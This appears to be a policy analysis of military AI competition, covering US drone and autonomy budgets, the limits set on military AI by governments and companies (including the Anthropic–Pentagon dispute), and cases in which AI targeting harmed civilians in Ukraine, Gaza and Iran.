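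In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for over $74 billion for drones and defences against them in the 2027 fiscal year, which began that October (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). A year earlier it had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). If the categories match, the new request was about four and a half times as large.

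Most of the increase was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests autonomous systems and works on integrating them. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also requests $46 billion for government-owned AI computing.

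Routine replacement can't explain growth this fast, but the growth need not be a reaction to a rival. When officials presented the budget, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine, which can fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. The US was therefore copying a partner's success, although it also had to consider facing such weapons itself.

An earlier programme had a clearer link to China. Under Replicator, which the Biden administration announced in August 2023, the Pentagon planned to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). By the two-year deadline, the programme had apparently fielded only hundreds, according to a Washington Times review cited by DroneXL (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over its work.

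### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate military service. The command would both buy drones and use them, so that troops and engineers could adapt designs together. Hegseth again gave Ukraine as the reason, saying the war showed the need for a system built to adapt quickly.

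An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders set these deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- By 4 December 2026, send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics.
- By 31 December 2026, consult Congress on the command's powers.
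- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, begin initial operations.

A permanent command would be good evidence of a lasting commitment to autonomous weapons, because it could keep pressing for them long after one year's budget ran out. But the plan needs legislation. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included a command for autonomous systems in its defence policy bill. But by December, support for it in that bill looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Myers (2026) explained in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money was also in doubt. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

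US Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean, set up its own autonomous warfare command in April 2026 (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). No country in the region has armed forces comparable to those of the US, so this looks more like the spread of a useful technology than a response to a rival.

### Scharre's objection

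Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described an "adoption competition" and said AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He argued that armies gain more from working out how to use a technology, as they once had to with tanks and aircraft, than from getting it first or having the best version.

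The 1% figure was plausible when Scharre gave it. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3% of that year's defence budget. For 2027, the share depends on what counts as AI and on whether one uses the Pentagon's request or what Congress has offered. In the table, the Pentagon's figures are shares of its total request of $1,450 billion, and the Senate's figure is a share of its bill of nearly $1,100 billion. The categories overlap.

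| Spending for 2027 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request: AI computing, AI-enabled deterrence and pace-setting projects | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| Pentagon request: AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| Pentagon request: drones and counter-drone systems | $74.2 billion | 5.1% |
| Pentagon request: next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
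| Senate bill: drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The figure for AI and joint command and control comes from DefenseScoop. All $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy was in a separate $350 billion request, which the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work. He said the White House would look for "different vehicles" for the money.

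In its regular spending bills, Congress offered much less than the Pentagon requested. Senate appropriators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and $47.2 billion for munitions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion, which is less than 2% of the Pentagon's request but more than four times what the group received in 2026.

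Scharre's 1% is therefore out of date as a measure of what the Pentagon wants, but it may be close to what Congress will pay for. The Senate figure leaves out AI spending elsewhere in the budget, so the true share is probably higher than 0.6%. Replicator also supports his argument about adoption, since the Pentagon had a programme and a deadline and still fielded far fewer drones than it planned.

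Scharre worries about an arms race in speed, in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster. Such a race might have little effect on defence budgets, because an army can let software make more decisions without buying a new weapon.

### China

The Chinese government publishes little about its military AI programmes. Chinese strategists write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout surveillance, command and weapons. They see it as the stage after "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and precision weapons. Chinese officials wrote in the country's 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Unlike Hegseth in his public memorandum, they named their rival, accusing the US of using new technology to pursue "absolute military superiority". They also warned that China could fall further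 behind technologically.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1% of China's official defence budget. The report covered only public contracts, so the real total may have been higher. It is also too old to show whether China has sped up in response to American plans.

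More recent figures mostly describe Chinese industry. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, an essay calling for a faster Western build-up, that Chinese manufacturers were expected to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. He also thinks that China leads the world in software for controlling swarms, and mentions displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones. China's armed forces could draw on this industry in a war, but factory output is not a measure of how many drones the military has ordered. Ferguson adds that China lacks battlefield data for training military AI because it has not fought a war since 1979.

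In a 2025 exercise, China also showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, according to Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. An exercise shows that a prototype exists, but not how many robots the military will buy.

Some people in China favour limits. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that China and the US should take the lead in making rules for military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). But Zhou no longer speaks for the armed forces.

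### Russia, Ukraine and Britain

Russia and Ukraine come closest to a textbook arms race. Ferguson writes that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and that President Volodymyr Zelensky expects it to produce ten million in 2026. Ukrainian manufacturers work directly with units at the front and revise their products within weeks as conditions change. Russia also mass-produces drones, and Quaranto reports that it is rapidly expanding its output of attack drones with Iranian support. By comparison, the Pentagon planned in December 2025 to raise its drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which Ferguson puts at about a twentieth of Ukraine's output.

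These numbers are evidence of a drone race more than an AI race. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that people still remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine, though both armies have since added more AI. Russia and Ukraine are also at war, so each would be trying to outproduce the other even without AI.

Britain is spending more on autonomous weapons without matching any particular rival programme. Its government plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). That is about a seventh of what the Pentagon requested for AI computing in a single year. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A month later, it announced a partnership with the US on AI and autonomy.

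Cole and Wilkinson describe Britain as one of many countries racing to invest. They also mention reasons to invest other than a rival's AI, including NATO's spending targets and the advantages that AI gave armies in Ukraine and Iran. Fear of Russia helps explain the NATO targets, but it would also lead Britain to buy more conventional weapons.

### Frontier models and chips

Companies competing for customers build most frontier AI. The Pentagon mainly wants quick access to their models, though its $46 billion computing request included a "strategic training core", which could give it a larger role in developing models.

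Some analysts doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and Chinese policy partly supports this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The plan does not rule out a secret project, and Chinese companies are building strong models. Ferguson believes that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. The American government could mistake this commercial progress for a state programme to build superintelligence, much as it once overestimated the Soviet missile force.

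The contest over chips is easier to trace to rivalry between the US and China. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses, and China has since put more state money into making its own. But the US has not applied its controls consistently. Ferguson complains that technology companies used their political influence to weaken them, and that American and European firms helped China get around them. He thinks China now has a strong, self-sustaining AI industry.

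Of the three contests, the one to field military AI best fits the definition of an arms race, because governments are building up forces and Russia and Ukraine are visibly responding to each other. The US and China fit it less well. Both governments describe a competition, but no public figures establish that either one's military AI spending follows the other's. The US and China do respond to each other in the chip contest, but chips have many civilian uses. The contest in frontier AI is still largely commercial.

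### What the word "race" does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could help start one. In a trust dilemma, a state would be less willing to hold back if a rival declared that it was racing. Quaranto similarly criticizes the American focus on winning, arguing that a winner-takes-all approach could make future conflicts or disasters more likely. He argues that powerful countries could begin with voluntary safeguards, on their own or in pairs.

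Ferguson uses the word "race" because he thinks the West is falling behind, and avoiding the word would not stop a rival that was already building up. But officials can overstate a race. Hegseth's memorandum was public for months before Vought conceded that the money was unlikely to arrive as planned. Chinese planners who took the memorandum at face value would have expected a much larger American build-up than Congress has so far agreed to fund.

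## What happens to limits that governments and companies set for themselves?

Most of the specific limits on military AI are self-imposed by governments and companies, which can drop them without anyone's permission. In the race models, a competitor that holds back while its rivals press on usually ends up worse off. If that pressure is at work, self-imposed limits should weaken as rivals advance, and the people who weaken them should point to those rivals. But limits can also weaken without a foreign rival, as when a new government drops one because it dislikes its predecessor's rules, or a company drops one to win a customer.

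Most of the evidence is American, because the US publishes more about its military policy than China or Russia does, and its courts, auditors and legislators examine that policy in public.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that Scharre's team drafted. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, reported that the Pentagon issued it in November 2012 to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody meant to make, less likely. Human mistakes, software errors, lost communications or enemy hacking could cause such failures.

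The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development begins and again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

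The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, acknowledged this when the department reissued the directive in January 2023, according to SOFREP's *DOD on Killer AI Robots*. He attributed the timing to bureaucracy, since the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel such directives every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement, also mentioned changes in technology and the security environment, but stressed that the core of the policy was the same.

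The 2023 version of the Pentagon's guidance on autonomous weapons made the limit easier to apply. Scharre said that under the old version, officials did not know whom to approach for a review. The new version set out the procedure and created a working group to support it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). China was already investing in military AI at the time, so a rival's progress does not always lead a government to loosen its rules.

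The directive covers less than its reputation suggests. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it covers weapons such as guided missiles and drones and has no specific testing rules for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should also treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Until the Pentagon does, an officer could rely heavily on targeting software without triggering the review that an autonomous drone would need.

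### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026, without telling the public, the US military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how forces decide what to hit. Bloomberg News saw the text and described it that June in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that the military will move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

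This document comes closer to the reasoning in the race models than any other American document on human control. Chinese planners could write the same sentence about the US, and each side's version would give the other a reason to keep its own.

The sentence is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The military had last updated the doctrine in September 2024, under Joe Biden, and a spokesperson said the new edition resulted from a process lasting several years. Some of the thinking may therefore predate Donald Trump's return to office, though nobody outside the Pentagon knows when the drafters added the sentence.

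Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He justified speeding up military AI by saying that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and by making the race argument that competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

The memorandum replaced one that Biden had signed in October 2024 and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only. Trump kept some safeguards, including requirements that agencies test AI systems and be able to monitor and correct them.

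He also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text, with its reviews and its requirement of human judgment, seems to remain in force. The department may have finished an update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a chance to loosen the rules every year instead of every ten years.

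### What happens to guidelines in practice

A government can also let a limit lapse without changing a word of it. In 2021 the Pentagon sent its staff a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked how 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were following them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, which the GAO published on 14 October:

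- Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.
- Officials on four projects told the auditors that their requirements did not align with the tenets.
- Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after troops began to use it.

The sample is small, and the results don't show that any system is unsafe, but they do show how little a memo can enforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are not a formal department instruction. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 posts for the division that teaches staff about the tenets, but it had filled only three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

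Officials told the GAO that better access to expert staff would help. An underfunded office would lack such staff even without a race, but the shortage also fits the preference for speed in Hegseth's January memorandum. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Budget choices like these could weaken testing, as the race models predict, but the public record does not show whether officials made them with a rival in mind.

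### Google and OpenAI drop their bans

Technology companies had their own limits, some of them stricter than the Pentagon's. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed those words, as The Intercept first reported, but still forbade people to develop or use weapons with its services. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. It did not mention foreign rivals in that explanation, but in December 2024 OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril mentioned the race between the US and China when they announced a partnership on defences against drones.

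Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

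Google's explanation fits the race models better than OpenAI's does. However, Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, and Google's American competitors were already moving into defence. OpenAI was working with Anduril, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024. These companies, unlike Chinese ones, could win US defence contracts in Google's place. Commercial competition can therefore weaken a company's limits even if its government has no foreign rival. An international agreement would help only if it restricted what armed forces may buy or use, because then no company would lose a sale by refusing to supply what the agreement banned.

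### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which already used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. More reliable models could remove only the first of these objections.

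Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department stop using a company's products and bar its own contractors from using them in defence work. He issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

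The courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that officials had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In Washington, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but considered motives irrelevant under the 2018 law in its case. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not treat "a contractor's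 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands in the meantime, and the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems.

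The Pentagon's case in court was about control of a supplier. Even a government with no serious rival would object if a contractor could decide which missions its software would perform. The June memorandum made this objection general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a temporary waiver. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

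Seventeen former national security officials, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, warned the appeals court that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against this. On 8 July, four months after the designation, it published principles that prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" under its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These bans closely resemble the ones Anthropic had wanted.

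The Pentagon may find a written promise easier to accept than a model that refuses. But the strength of that promise depends on how its terms are defined, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people on all sides cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If OpenAI's contracts rely on the Pentagon's definition, officials could change what the contracts ban by rewriting Directive 3000.09.

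### Limits that held or grew

Some American legislators have tried to strengthen the Pentagon's limits. A section of the 2026 defence policy act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about waivers of the directive's requirements. Just Security reports that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of their content into its draft of the 2027 act.

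The committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it. It would also specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the system chose its targets. The Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered.

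The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which Democratic leaders had largely written. It also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies and left lethal autonomous weapons legal. Most of the new limits would put the US at little disadvantage in a competition with China. An off switch and good failure data help protect an army that uses AI, and the military would gain little from letting software start a nuclear war. The committee did not require a human decision before each strike, which would have constrained the military more.

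Even this text may not become law. The House version only tells the Pentagon to update its directive, and *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises it for lacking stronger rules on human control. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's bill stalled. In mid-November, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The incoming Democratic majority would then start again, probably with Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text behind the Senate's rules, as committee chair.

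Companies have also added limits, mostly on how they develop models. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic held back while its competitors remained free to continue, contrary to what the simplest race model predicts.

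But the delay was short, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company could accept a delay that short in almost any race.

Days later, on 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because all six face the same deadlines, complying puts none of them at much of a disadvantage to the others. The published commitments concern model safety and do not limit what armed forces may do with the models.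 All six companies are American, so the accord does not address competition from China.

The states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons were still pressing for them at Geneva in November 2026, although the US had turned against even the UN's non-binding resolutions. Their persistence is only modest evidence of self-restraint, because a government can support a treaty while buying the weapons the treaty would restrict. Many of these states are also unlikely to lead in such weapons, and would gain from a rule that held back stronger powers.

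### Rivalry, politics or sales

The cases in which officials or companies loosened a limit have different explanations.

| Change | Reason given in public | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends its ban on military uses, 2024 | National security work that fits its mission | Sales |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Global competition and democratic leadership | Sales and rivalry, hard to separate |
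| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Speed of war and adversaries' progress | Rivalry |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Past bureaucracy and competitors' conduct | Change of government, with rivalry as a further reason |
| Anthropic's designation, 2026 | Unreliable supplier | Government control over contractors |

Rivalry is the best explanation for only one of the five, the targeting doctrine, and its drafters described what the military might need in future. Even in that case, the public reason may not be the real one. The rivalry explanation would be more convincing if officials named a specific Chinese or Russian system that the old limits kept the US from matching, but in published statements they refer only to competitors and adversaries in general.

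A change of government explains the timing of the memorandum better than rivalry does. Biden's officials faced the same competitors in October 2024 and wrote stricter guidance. A treaty could have made that guidance harder to discard, since Trump would have had to withdraw from the treaty openly, and other governments could have responded. A treaty would have helped in this way even without rivalry, but only if the US had joined it.

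In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", which include fully autonomous weapons because no law bans them. If the US had accepted a treaty requiring a human decision before each strike, the phrase would have excluded such weapons, and Anthropic would have had one less thing to argue about. Congress could also exclude them by passing a law, without waiting for China or Russia. The Senate committee's text would still allow fully autonomous weapons as long as a human could supervise and stop them.

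## What has AI done in recent wars?

When the Geneva talks ended in November 2026, Mother Jones (2026) cited the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and Sudan as signs that AI was already in use on the battlefield. Any harm AI did in a war may not be due to the lack of a treaty. A binding framework would have changed the outcome only if the state using the system had accepted it, it covered that kind of system, and one of its rules addressed what went wrong. Humanitarian law already forbids many of the acts that soldiers allegedly committed in these wars, and a commander who ignored those rules might have ignored a new one too.

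### Ukraine: the drone at the petrol station

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio signals, so a pilot can lose contact with a drone just as it nears its target. Many drones therefore carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres. Usually, a person picks or confirms the target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still chooses what it attacks.

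On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, but that software chose the target there. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

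The specialists inferred this partly because the wreckage had no antennas for remote control. They also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer designed for robots. Its data was unencrypted, so they could read the code listing the kinds of object the software would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its own but denied selling it in Russia. The evidence comes from wreckage in Ukrainian hands, but hardware and code are harder to dispute than a witness's account.

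Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. People chose the petrol station, so Cole and Wilkinson go too far in describing the deaths as reportedly the first in Ukraine from a weapon with "no human involvement". But the drone fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, because no person selected or confirmed the final target.

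Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects, including petrol stations unless they contribute to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. If this station was purely civilian, the operators broke the law when they launched the drone, whatever its software did later. If it was a lawful target, they still had to judge whether an experimental drone could hit a fuel tank without killing people nearby.

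Existing law gives little guidance on that judgment. Additional Protocol I requires Russia to review its new weapons but sets no testing standard. An AI-specific framework could require a minimum level of testing before an army uses such a drone in a city. Russia would probably have refused to join, since it opposed even the word "negotiate" in Geneva, so a framework would probably not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia.

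### Gaza: the Lavender allegations

The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The most serious allegations concern the Lavender system, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024.

Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Early in the war, they said, commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

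The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. Both sides therefore agree that the army had a database on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether software picked out the suspects and how carefully people checked them. The army holds the records that could settle this dispute. Cole and Wilkinson note that Amnesty International and an independent UN commission have accused Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender, and that Israel denies this. The documentary *NAZA* revived the allegations in 2026.

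If the officers' account is right, some of the alleged failures were already illegal. The rule of proportionality still applies when software proposes the target, so an army that accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant is responsible for that decision. The law is less clear about how carefully a person must check each target. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets but sets no minimum review time, and during a large bombing campaign a commander can argue that little more was feasible.

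One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, the list would take more than 12,000 hours. A minimum review time would limit how quickly an army could turn a computer-generated list into strikes, but it could become a formality if officers waited out the 20 minutes without looking at anything new.

Such a rule would probably not have applied to Lavender, because Israel opposes binding rules and the Geneva talks leave out decision-support software. A treaty from those talks could have banned a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia while permitting a system that proposed thousands of people as targets, as long as an officer approved each one.

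### Iran: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. The first hit the lower floor and another the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Nobody has published a final death toll. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, mostly children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

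In September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the naval base next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The US has not directly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

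The mission's finding does not mean that the planners knew the building was a school. Bloomberg reconstructed the Pentagon's unpublished investigation from officials familiar with it, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* sets out the sequence:

- The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
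- Satellite images had shown civilian features such as a playground for years. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.
- The site entered the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps planners to prioritise targets.
- Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, so staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets.
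- Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.

The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined the site.

Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target in the Iran school strike. AI had a smaller role in the fuller account, because people had classified the site as military years before Palantir's Maven software processed it. Some personnel had expected Maven to spot outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. However, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the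 causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

Attackers already have a duty to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) argued that the US appeared not to have done so. Armies also made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military supply office. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

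AI probably made the mistake harder to catch in 2026 because it helped planners prepare so many strikes so quickly. A record-keeping rule would have dealt with the failure directly. It could have required the software to show reviewers when someone last confirmed that a building was military, and to flag any later observation that contradicted this. The US has since adopted something similar on its own. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess intelligence and flag inconsistencies. But the software still cannot correct the main database.

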